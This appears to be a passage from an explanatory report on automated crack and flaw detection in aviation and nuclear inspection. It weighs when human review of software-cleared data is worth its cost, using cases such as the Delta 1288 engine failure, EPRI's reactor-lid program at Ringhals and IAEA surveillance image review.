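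In practice, the software doesn't receive an identical image each time, because the crack grows and the camera or probe moves. A crack that is invisible at 0.10 inch may be obvious at 0.63 inch. The one-in-10 figure is therefore an upper limit for this example, but the software could still miss a crack more than once if its shape is unfamiliar or dirt hides it.

Using a different method at some inspections would help more than repeating the same one. Suppose the software can't detect 5% of cracks, however often it is used, and a person can find 60% of those. Having a person read one of the three inspections would cut the share of cracks that escape from about 5% to about 2%, for a third of the cost of having a person read all three. The human reading would be more likely to find a crack late in its growth, but an airline usually can't know when a crack started, so it can't time the reading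 that way.

### Inspectors in tests and in workshops

*Inspection reliability of a Nortec-30 Eddyscan system* describes a Sandia National Laboratories test of how well an inspector could find small cracks around the fasteners that join sheets of aircraft skin. The inspector used an eddy-current instrument on simulated joints without knowing how many cracks there were or where. The results showed with high confidence that the system could detect cracks of 0.06 to 0.07 inch under countersunk fasteners.

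In the invented example above, reducing the detectable size from 0.10 to 0.07 inch would give the airline about 1,500 more flights in which to find the crack. But the result comes from one inspector and one instrument, and a test piece on a bench is easier to inspect than an aircraft. Sandia also worked on a larger experiment, *Reliability Assessment at Airline Inspection Facilities*, to measure POD for this kind of joint where airlines do the work.

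Workshop conditions can greatly affect inspection. On 6 July 1996, the left engine of Delta Air Lines flight 1288 broke apart as the plane began take-off from Pensacola, Florida. Debris from the engine's fan hub, the titanium disc that holds the front blades, killed two passengers and seriously injured two others. A crack had been growing from one of the hub's bolt holes almost since the hub entered service.

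Delta had inspected the hub with fluorescent penetrant. In this method, technicians clean a part, cover it with a glowing liquid that seeps into cracks, and remove the excess. They then apply a powder that draws the trapped liquid back out, and an inspector looks for glowing lines under ultraviolet light. Metallurgical evidence in the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report (NTSB, 2022) shows that at Delta's last penetrant inspection, the crack ran about 0.46 inch along the rear face of the hub and 0.90 inch along the wall of the hole.

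The crack in the hub totaled 1.36 inches. Penetrant inspection can reliably find cracks as small as about 0.10 inch, according to data in *McDonnell Douglas MD-88*, a review of the accident by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's technical team concluded that the probability of detecting a crack as long as the one in the hub should have been above 95%. Yet the inspection missed it, and the hub flew at least 1,142 more times before it failed.

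When the FAA team visited Delta's workshop that August, it found little assurance that parts were clean enough for the test to work. The solvent contained a lot of fluorescent material. One inspector smeared an area of a part before looking at it. Another struggled to see inside a hole because the ring holding the part glowed behind it, and the glove the inspector used to block the glow was contaminated too.

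The NTSB couldn't establish whether the process or the inspector had failed, so it is unclear whether a second inspector would have helped. If water had kept the liquid out of the crack, there would have been nothing to see, and a second inspector would have missed it too. A second inspector could have caught the crack if it was glowing and the first overlooked it.

NTSB (2022) lists the inspector's low expectation of finding a crack in this type of hub as one possible reason for a human error. This resembles the prevalence effect in searches for rare targets, but one accident can't show that the effect was responsible. The NTSB also found that regulators needed better tests of whether inspectors could find defects on realistic parts.

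### The check at the factory

The hub had also passed an earlier inspection at Volvo, which machined it for the engine maker Pratt & Whitney. Drilling had overheated and damaged the metal around the hole. An inspector using a chemical etch noticed marks where the cracks later started, but the marks didn't match any template for rejectable damage. Another inspector then checked the surface with a pointed stylus and found nothing wrong.

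A stylus can find a ridge or a dent but not a change in the metal's structure, so the second check had practically no chance of catching this fault, however careful the inspector was. A second check helps only if it can detect what the first may have missed. The templates had the same weakness as the fixed rules in the reactor-tube software described earlier.

Volvo had changed from a drill that it withdrew repeatedly to clear metal chips to one that cut each hole in a single pass. Pratt & Whitney called the change "insignificant" because later machining would remove more than 0.010 inch of metal, which engineers thought would remove any damage, but in this case the damage went deeper. Nobody had put metal drilled the new way under a microscope before approving the process. An inspection service could make the same kind of mistake when it calls a software update minor.

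### What regulators changed

Before the accident, the FAA treated the hub as a "safe life" part, which could fly 20,000 times without inspection unless an engine shop removed it while taking the engine apart for another reason. The FAA assumed that the hub left the factory without defects.

The NTSB's *Uncontained Engine Failure Delta Air Lines Flight 1288 McDonnell Douglas MD-88, N927DA* recommends inspection intervals short enough that a crack missed once would be inspected again before it caused a failure. This is the central idea of damage tolerance. The NTSB also wanted research into how long inspectors can work before their performance declines, and a way to record which areas of a part they have already examined.

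The FAA stopped assuming that such parts leave the factory free of defects. Its later directives require enhanced inspections of selected critical parts whenever a shop takes an engine apart far enough to expose them as separate pieces. A new engine regulation requires manufacturers to plan how they will design, make and manage each life-limited part, and FAA guidance covers damage-tolerance analysis for holes in rotating parts. The FAA and 11 engine companies also set up a shared database of manufacturing faults.

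If mechanics inspect a part only when they take the engine apart, a defect they miss may cause the part to fail before the next inspection. For this type of hub, however, the FAA separately required repeated inspections using both penetrant and eddy currents. Using both methods makes it less likely that a single problem, such as a badly cleaned part, will cause a defect to be missed.

### Software that searches for cracks

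By 2004, the US Air Force had begun using software to detect cracks. Lindgren describes a system that analyzes ultrasonic signals from a structural beam in the wing of the C-130, a military transport aircraft. Its developers refined it using more than 2,000 inspection opportunities on salvaged and imitation parts, then ran a full probability of detection (POD) study before using it on aircraft.

Field teams collected the signals and checked their quality. The software then sent suspected cracks to an engineer, who decided whether they were real. Lindgren doesn't describe anyone rereading the signals the software cleared, so in effect people reviewed only its flags.

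The C-130 system is a more useful precedent for dropping review than most newer aviation software. The Air Force used it for one structure and one kind of damage, and tested it on realistic parts first. A program that must find every kind of damage on the outside of an airliner would need much broader evidence. Lindgren still favours keeping inspectors involved, partly because they can notice bad data and unusual signals that the software wasn't designed to interpret.

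### Drones and borescopes

Drones can photograph an aircraft's exterior much faster than people can inspect it from platforms. In 2024 the FAA accepted Delta's plan to use drones for visual inspections, starting with those done after lightning strikes. Delta's *Industry first* says that trained technicians and inspectors still evaluate the photographs to decide whether the aircraft is fit to fly, and that the drones help them decide up to 82% faster.

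Aviation Week's *Aircraft Inspections With Drones Accelerate Toward Next Evolution* (2025) reports that a manual inspection at Delta averages about 16 hours. A drone can photograph a narrowbody aircraft in under 90 minutes and a widebody in under two hours. An 82% reduction from 16 hours would leave just under three hours, so photography is probably only part of the remaining work.

The FAA has authorised United to use drones for inspections after events such as a lightning strike, and Austrian Airlines and KLM also use them. Airbus has approved drones from the suppliers Mainblades and Donecle, and Boeing has added drones to its 737 maintenance manual. An airline can use a manufacturer's procedure or persuade its own regulator that a drone inspection is equivalent to the traditional one. To persuade its regulator, Delta compared the two methods across different shifts, technicians and aircraft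 types.

These approvals cover using drones to take photographs, but not using software to decide whether the photographs show damage. Delta's maintenance team looks at every photograph, and the airline told Aviation Week that it needed many more discussions with regulators before disclosing any plans for AI. Mainblades already has software that marks possible damage, but its chief executive, Dejan Borota, says current approvals still require people to review the photographs.

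Borota says users spend 20 to 30 seconds on each photograph and hopes AI will reduce this to less than 10. Donecle's chief executive, Matthieu Claybrough, suggests software could eventually remove 500 easy photographs from the 1,000 taken of a large aircraft. The next table compares these two ways of saving time, assuming a photograph takes 25 seconds to review without AI and 10 seconds with it.

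| Arrangement | Photographs a person sees | Review time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000 | 6.9 hours |
| AI helps with every photograph | 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
| AI removes half, with no help on the rest | 500 | 3.5 hours |
| AI removes half and helps with the rest | 500 | 1.4 hours |

Helping reviewers inspect photographs faster saves more time than removing half of the photographs. With that help, skipping review of 500 photographs saves another 1.4 hours per aircraft, or about $83 if a reviewer costs $60 an hour. If missed damage costs $100,000 on average and reviewers catch 80% of what the software misses, skipping those photographs saves money only if the software wrongly clears fewer than about one damaged area per 960 aircraft.

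The result is very different if the aircraft has to wait for the review to finish. If each extra hour on the ground costs $5,000, those 1.4 hours cost about $7,000 including wages, and the break-even rises to about one missed damaged area per 11 aircraft. An airline can avoid much of this delay by reviewing photographs while the drone is still flying, as Delta does, and should try that before dropping the review because of delay.

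Claybrough says people are better at finding large or unexpected damage, while AI is better at finding small cracks and lightning marks. If so, a person and the software would miss different things and should work well together. But removing the "easy" photographs from human review would lose part of that advantage, because the software may classify a photograph with unexpected damage as easy. Claybrough's claim is a supplier's description of its own technology, so an airline should measure what people and the software each miss before relying on it.

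GE's AI for borescope images could reduce human inspection without replacing the person who releases the engine or aircraft. If technicians looked only at the images the software selected, the benefit of repeated borescope inspections would depend on the software making different errors each time.

When Aviation Week asked about certifying AI for drone inspections, the FAA and EASA referred to their AI road maps. In its road map, EASA places today's systems at the first level, where AI helps people make decisions. EASA doesn't expect systems whose decisions people can't override until at least 2035 to 2050. Claybrough expects AI to be fully qualified to complete drone-inspection tasks around 2028.

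Singapore's regulator has set out a simpler test, under which a company would have to show that results were similar to or better than an aircraft engineer's. No one had asked the regulator to approve AI for drone inspections when Aviation Week published its article. The test is reasonable for a single inspection after a lightning strike. For cracks that inspectors have several chances to find, the company should also show how often the software misses the same crack again as it grows.

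## Nuclear plant inspection

The walls of steam generator tubes are the thinnest part of the barrier that holds in a pressurized water reactor's radioactive coolant. They were 1.27 millimetres thick in the mock-up Argonne used for its tests. Plants inspect hundreds or thousands of tubes during a shutdown, and software has helped to read the results since the early 1980s. Some plants have let software read the data without a person reading it as well. Plants use ultrasonic tests on thicker parts such as welds, and the software that reads those tests is much newer.

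### Reading a tube

The coil produces a signal as it moves through a tube. The signal's voltage tends to grow with the amount of metal missing. Its timing, or phase, depends on the depth of the flaw, because eddy currents deep in the wall lag behind those near the coil. To convert phase into depth, technicians first run the coil through a sample tube with holes that go 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the way through the wall.

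The steel plates that support the tubes also produce signals, which can hide a crack beside a plate, so the coil works at several frequencies. Argonne used 20, 100, 200 and 400 kilohertz. The lowest frequency locates the plates, and combining the signals at 100 and 400 kilohertz cancels most of a plate's effect. At Argonne's settings, a 20-metre tube would give about 30,000 readings at each frequency.

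Traditionally, a primary and a secondary analyst each read all the data independently. A resolution analyst then settles any differences, much as arbitration does in breast screening. Quality Magazine's *Advancing NDT Analysis* confirms that most procedures call for two analyses and an independent third review. EPRI (2013), the power industry's research institute, explains in slides for a meeting with the NRC that either analysis may be manual or automatic.

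That choice let software replace people one at a time. *Automated analysis of eddy current data* describes an early system that matched human analysts in speed, accuracy and precision. By 2016, plants typically paired a manual analysis with an automated one and were increasingly using two automated ones, according to an interview in Nuclear Plant Journal (2016). The software maker Zetec (2016) cited a growing shortage of qualified analysts as one reason for the change.

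| Arrangement | Analyses | People who need to look at a tube if the software reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Two people | 2 |
| Mixed | One person, one program | 1 |
| Dual automated | Two independent programs | 0 |
| Single integrated | One package with several independent algorithms | 0 |
| Single pass | One program, once | 0 |

By 2013, two American utilities had already dropped human reading, as in the last row of the table. They departed from the industry's guidelines and sent EPRI and the NRC a written justification. Both had replacement steam generators with tubes of Alloy 690, which resists cracking better than the older Alloy 600. Dropping human reading where they expected the fewest defects was consistent with the break-even calculation.

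### Qualifying the software

NUREG/CR-7217, the NRC report on Argonne's work, describes the tests that software had to pass under Revision 7 (2006) of EPRI's guidelines. The vendor usually runs the first test, which uses a general database of tube signals. The software must show a probability of detection (POD) of at least 80% with 90% confidence in every category of flaw. Detecting 11 out of 11 flaws in a category would meet this standard. The second test uses signals from the plant itself and from similar plants, including kinds of damage that haven't appeared at the plant yet but might.

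Because each category is tested separately, a program that found 95% of wear marks but only half of the cracks would fail, even if its average were respectable. The standard is still lower than the 90/95 usual in aviation, and a program that barely meets it could miss one flaw in five.

The general test records false calls but doesn't count them against the software. A program that flagged every tube would pass, so a vendor has reason to set its thresholds low. Each plant then decides how many false calls it will accept. This division is sensible if false calls only take up analysts' time, because that burden is easier to judge at each plant than in a national test.

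If two programs replace both analysts, Revision 7 requires the programs to be independent. Buying them from different vendors isn't enough if they detect signals in similar ways. A second reader, whether human or program, adds little if it misses the same flaws as the first.

The guidelines also recommended that at least one human team review how the programs had classified the signals they reported. Because this review covers only reported signals, it would catch a dent that the software had called a crack, but not a crack that neither program had reported.

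### The Argonne mock-up

Argonne tested Zetec's software on a mock-up of a steam generator with 400 tubes, each made of nine short test sections and a plain length at the top. The mock-up contained about 310 flaws, most of them laboratory-grown cracks. For comparison, Argonne had the results of human analysts who had read the same mock-up in an earlier exercise. *Eddy Current Reliability Results from the Steam Generator Mock-up Analysis Round-Robin* (Kupperman, Bakhtiari and colleagues, 2009) describes that exercise.

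The software detected flaws as well as or better than the analysts if Argonne accepted more false calls. It applied several sets of rules to the same stretch of tube and reported any signal that met every condition in at least one set. Adding a set can therefore raise the number of flaws found and the number of false calls, but never lower either. Where the tubes pass through the thick plate at the bottom, the signals were so noisy that Argonne didn't calculate a probability of detection.

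Both the software and the analysts probably did better in this comparison than they would in a plant. Argonne adjusted the software's rules using some of the mock-up's own tubes, but a plant has to set them before it knows where its flaws are. The analysts were reading tubes with far more flaws than usual, and people tend to find a larger share of targets when targets are common. About half of the flaws also went more than 80% of the way through the wall, so the mock-up is a better test of finding deep cracks than shallow ones.

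Some of the software's failures came from how it divides up a tube, not from faint signals. It applies different rules to different regions of the tube, so it first has to locate the support plates. If it mislabels a plate, or if a plate has moved, it can apply the wrong rules and miss a crack. It can also miss a flaw that falls in a gap between two regions. A plant could catch many of these faults by checking that the software has covered the whole tube, which takes much less time than rereading the data.

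The software may miss new kinds of damage because it searches for signals like those in its qualification database. The NRC report recommends keeping some manual analysis, either as part of the process or as oversight, especially where programs have replaced both analysts.

### Rules for data that nobody reads

All US nuclear utilities have adopted an industry framework called NEI 97-06, whose details are in EPRI's own guidelines (EPRI, 2025). The latest tube examination guidelines, Revision 9, aren't public. EPRI sent a copy to the regulator, the NRC, in October 2025 and asked it to withhold the document (Cothron, 2025). Outsiders therefore can't readily check what Revision 9 requires when no person reads the data.

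The previous version evidently allowed this. The reactor company Framatome (2025) says its AIDA software complies with Revision 8 as a "single integrated automated analysis" that uses multiple algorithms. According to the company, AIDA takes one or two seconds per tube and typically needs a third of the crew that manual analysis does, and all of the utility EDF's French plants use it. EPRI's *Steam Generator Management Program (SGMP) Product Catalog* (2023) also lists a report on how to implement single-pass analysis and another on attaching a measure of confidence to the software's results. EPRI was thus advising its members on a practice that had begun as a deviation by two utilities.

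The rule is hard to judge because it isn't public. Requiring independent algorithms protects against some misses. People could catch others, including new damage, by reading a random sample of the cleared tubes, but the public documents don't show whether Revision 9 requires this.

### What a human reading is worth

The value of human review depends mainly on how many cracks the tubes contain. Suppose a plant inspects 10,000 tubes and an analyst spends three minutes on each, at $100 an hour. Reviewing them all costs $50,000. If the review keeps the reactor shut for six more hours, at $1 million a day, the total rises to $300,000.

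Suppose that 95% of missed cracks do no harm before the next inspection finds them. Another 4.9% leak and force a ten-day shutdown that costs $10 million, and 0.1% burst the tube and cost $200 million. The expected cost of a miss is then $690,000. If analysts catch half of the cracks that the software misses, human review saves an expected $345,000 for each crack the software misses.

| | Old tubes | New tubes |
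|---|---|---|
| Cracks per inspection, on average | 50 | 0.1 |
| Missed by software with 90% POD | 5 | 0.01 |
| Losses that a human reading prevents | $1,725,000 | $3,450 |
| Cost of the reading, with no delay | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost of the reading, with six hours' delay | $300,000 | $300,000 |

All these figures are invented, but the columns differ so much that more accurate figures would be unlikely to reverse either result. Human reading of the old tubes is worth the money even if it delays the restart, but for the new tubes it costs more than ten times what it saves.

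Dropping human review of new tubes is justified only if the crack rate stays low. Suppose a new kind of damage cracks 20 tubes and the software misses them all. An analyst who reads every tube would find about ten of the cracks and prevent $6.9 million in losses. Full reading costs $50,000, so it would pay for itself if such damage appeared in more than about one inspection in 140. Few engineers could say confidently whether the true chance is higher or lower.

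Auditing a sample makes the question less important. Having an analyst read a random tenth of the tubes costs $5,000 and gives a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20 cracks. If the analyst finds one, the plant can have the remaining tubes read before it restarts. This gives the plant almost two-thirds of the protection for a tenth of the price, if enough analysts are available at short notice.

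Human analysts don't reliably catch flaws in the data either. Modern Power Systems' *NRC urges review of bobbin coil data* describes flaws at Comanche Peak in Texas that the operator found "fortuitously", during a more comprehensive examination while looking for a leak. The NRC urged other plants to review their analysis procedures and analysts' training, but didn't require it. In February 2000 a tube failed at Indian Point 2, near New York City, although its operator had inspected that tube in 1997. NRC staff recalled putting a lot of effort into analysing the failure and its aftermath, work that a plant's own accounts would leave out.

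### Needless plugs

If analysts conclude that a tube is badly damaged, the plant usually plugs it at both ends. Water no longer flows through it, so the steam generator transfers a little less heat. A plant that has plugged too many tubes may have to run at lower power or buy new steam generators.

Suppose new steam generators cost $150 million and the plant needs them once it has plugged 2,000 tubes. Each needless plug uses up $75,000 worth of capacity. A 12-minute check of a flag costs $20, so the checks cover the cost of the analyst's time if they prevent more than one needless plug per 3,750 flags. But the analyst may also dismiss a real crack, which costs $690,000 on average, so the checks must prevent more than nine needless plugs for each real crack dismissed. In a plant that will close long before it runs short of tubes, a needless plug costs much less, and the analyst should dismiss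 flags more cautiously.

These calculations support having people review the data the machine flags even after they stop reviewing the data it clears, as they would under Revision 7's recommendation. Collecting less data can save more than cutting either kind of review. EPRI reports that eliminating one rotating-probe inspection saved at least $1 million per shutdown, or 20 times the cost of the human reading in this example. The savings include the time needed to run the probe, which a faster analyst or program can't reduce.

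### Four miles of ultrasound

The steel lid of a pressurized water reactor has 60 to 80 openings, called penetrations, for the tubes through which operators control the reaction. Inspectors look for cracks by moving a probe over the inside surface of each penetration. The probe sends sound waves into the metal and records the echoes. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) compares the results from one lid to four miles of data, in which the signs of a flaw might take up a quarter of an inch, or about one part in a million.

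Analysts read the data in shifts around the clock while the reactor is shut. The article cites an estimate that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) made for the NRC of about 90 minutes per penetration. At that rate, a whole lid takes 90 to 120 hours of one analyst's time, and following the guidance for a second independent review can double that.

EPRI developed a program that reads the data first and flags the parts an analyst should examine. It trained the program on data from cancelled or decommissioned components, and added artificial flaws for variety. In its summary of the 2022 and 2023 field trials, EPRI (2025) reports that one review shrank from four days to about four hours, and that a utility cut its review time from several days to under three hours.

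The program flagged about 3% of the data on average. Since 3% of 90 to 120 hours is roughly three hours, the reported savings are about what one would expect if analysts read the flagged data and little else. Almost all the time saved comes from not reading the data the program cleared.

If the reactor can't restart until the analysts finish, saving almost four days is worth nearly $4 million at $1 million a day. If repairs take longer than the analysis anyway, the plant saves only around 100 hours of wages, or $10,000. The trials ran separately from the formal inspections, so they showed only what a plant might save.

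Reading less data may also make people better at finding flaws. If all the signs of a flaw fall within the flagged 3%, they make up about one part in 30,000 of what the analyst reads, instead of one in a million. They are still very rare, but the analyst can reach them in the first few hours of a shift. EPRI says a plant can already use the program without qualifying it, as a backup to the ordinary analysis. This can only add to the flaws found, but analysts still have to read all the data.

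### Ringhals

In 2025, the Swedish utility Vattenfall used the program at two units of its Ringhals plant to screen all the data before analysts saw them. EPRI Journal calls this the first use of AI in a nuclear plant to need regulatory approval.

Sweden's qualification body first tested the method on metal samples containing known flaws. In the blind part of the test, the program had to find every flaw before the analysts could start. The analysts then received the flagged areas and access to all the other data, and everyone who took the test passed. This two-stage design is good because scoring only the final result might have hidden the program's misses if a skilled analyst had made up for them.

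After qualification, EPRI froze the program so that the version in use would remain the one that passed. The frozen program always gives the same output for the same data. The drawback is that any improvement needs a new qualification.

During the first shutdown, the analysts didn't trust the program and read all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it wasn't missing anything, and in the second shutdown the plant relied on it from the start. Their confidence is weak evidence that the program finds every flaw. If they had read 70 penetrations and found no missed flaws, they could have been 95% confident only that the program misses a flaw in fewer than about 4% of penetrations. If none of the 70 had a flaw, their check would not have tested how well the program finds flaws.

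The blind test is much better evidence, because its samples did contain flaws. Reading all the data during the first shutdown was still useful, because it could have revealed that the program failed on Ringhals's own data for a simple reason, such as a different probe or file format.

### Tests of weld software

The NRC has paid PNNL and Oak Ridge National Laboratory to test machine reading of other ultrasonic inspections. In *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025) tested TrueFlaw's commercial program Box on mock-ups of welds that join two different metals. Most of the flaws were cracks made by repeated heating and cooling.

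Box detected 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies 40 in total. The 95% range for the detection rate is about 81% to 99%. The slides use 44% both for the false call probability and for the share of flags that were right, but only the latter fits the other figures. On that basis, Box made about 84 flags, of which 37 were right and 47 were false.

This ratio would be far worse in a plant. If the same length of weld contained one flaw instead of 40, Box would still make about 47 false calls, and 98% of its flags would be wrong. An analyst could probably clear 47 flags quickly, but staying alert for the one real flaw would be harder.

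The vendor supplied a newer version in mid-2025. Elen reports in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that it found all 40 flaws but made more false calls. Finding all 40 would normally give 95% confidence in a POD above about 93%. But PNNL ran both versions on the same welds, so if the vendor had adjusted the program in response to the first results, the second test would be less convincing than one on new flaws.

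Oak Ridge's experiments show that a program can miss unfamiliar flaws entirely. Researchers trained a neural network on ultrasonic images of a steel plate with saw cuts, then tested it on images of a pipe section with cracks. It cleared all 480 test images, including the 128 that contained a flaw. Its accuracy was still 73%, because the other 352 images had no flaws.

Training on the same plate gave far better results on another pipe section, which contained both saw cuts and cracks. One network found 262 of 270 flaw images with no false calls. A network designed to detect anything unusual missed only one flaw image, but flagged 56% of the sound ones. So the Argonne report's warning about new damage applies to neural networks as well as to software with hand-written rules. A neural network learns its rules from examples, and can be just as likely to miss a flaw unlike those examples.

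### What regulators accept

The NRC's research has concentrated on assisted analysis, in which software helps a person, rather than fully automated examinations. Elen and colleagues judged in June 2025 that such programs were close to passing the performance tests for inspecting reactor lids. In December 2025, EPRI Journal reported that regulators support current uses, which keep analysts involved, but that analysis with no human review would need substantial further evidence and changes to regulations. EPRI is an industry body and was describing regulators in general; the NRC itself was still deciding what guidance to write. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) describes an NRC project to find where existing rules fall short for AI. The agenda for an NRC public meeting in January 2026 lists a talk on the agency's perspective on AI in inspection and an industry talk on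 how to qualify such programs (NRC, 2026).

The distinction between assisted and fully automated analysis is not sharp. If an analyst reads only the 3% of data that a program flags, the analysis is assisted, but inspection of the other 97% is fully automated. Regulators who want a person to catch the program's misses would have to require analysts to read at least a random sample of the data it did not flag.

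Automation has also gone further for steam generators than for reactor lids. Years ago, industry guidelines allowed American plants to replace both tube analysts with software, while software for lids is still entering use, and people review what it flags. Part of the reason may be that a steam generator has thousands of nearly identical tubes and decades of recorded signals, so a vendor can test a program on many examples of each known flaw. Cracks in reactor lids are much rarer, and EPRI had to ship its own samples to Sweden because Ringhals had none.

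### Surveillance pictures and deliberate concealment

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also review machine-sorted images, but they are looking for people who may be trying to deceive them. The agency checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses. Its sealed cameras photograph places such as used-fuel pools at set intervals for months. Review software picks out pictures that show a change within an area the inspector has marked, and newer programs use neural networks to recognise objects such as fuel containers. An inspector then looks at the selected pictures.

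Unlike a crack, a government hiding a transfer can choose when to act. It might dim the lights, block part of the view or make the transfer look like routine work. Hryniewicz's "evil demon", which misbehaves only when inspection is light, is a realistic model of the opponent here. A low error rate on ordinary pictures is therefore weak evidence of how the software would perform against someone who had studied it.

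Selective review is especially weak against a government that knows the selection rule. If inspectors always look at the highest-scoring pictures, the government only needs to keep its own scores low. It can't avoid a random sample this way. Suppose a transfer appears in ten pictures and the software clears them all. An inspector who checks a random 5% of the cleared pictures has a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the ten. If the transfer appears in only one picture, the chance falls to 5%, so taking pictures more often can help as much as checking more of them.

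Checking a sample can also deter a government from attempting the transfer. Suppose a government would lose four times as much from discovery as it would gain from success. Any chance of discovery above 20% would then deter it. For a transfer that appears in ten pictures, checking about 2.2% of the cleared ones is enough, if the inspector recognises what the picture shows. Nobody can measure a government's gains and losses this precisely, and the IAEA also relies on seals and on records of nuclear material. But the example shows why a long run of checks that find nothing isn't a reason to stop. The checks may be keeping the error rate low by deterring transfers, and it could rise once a government learns that nobody is looking.
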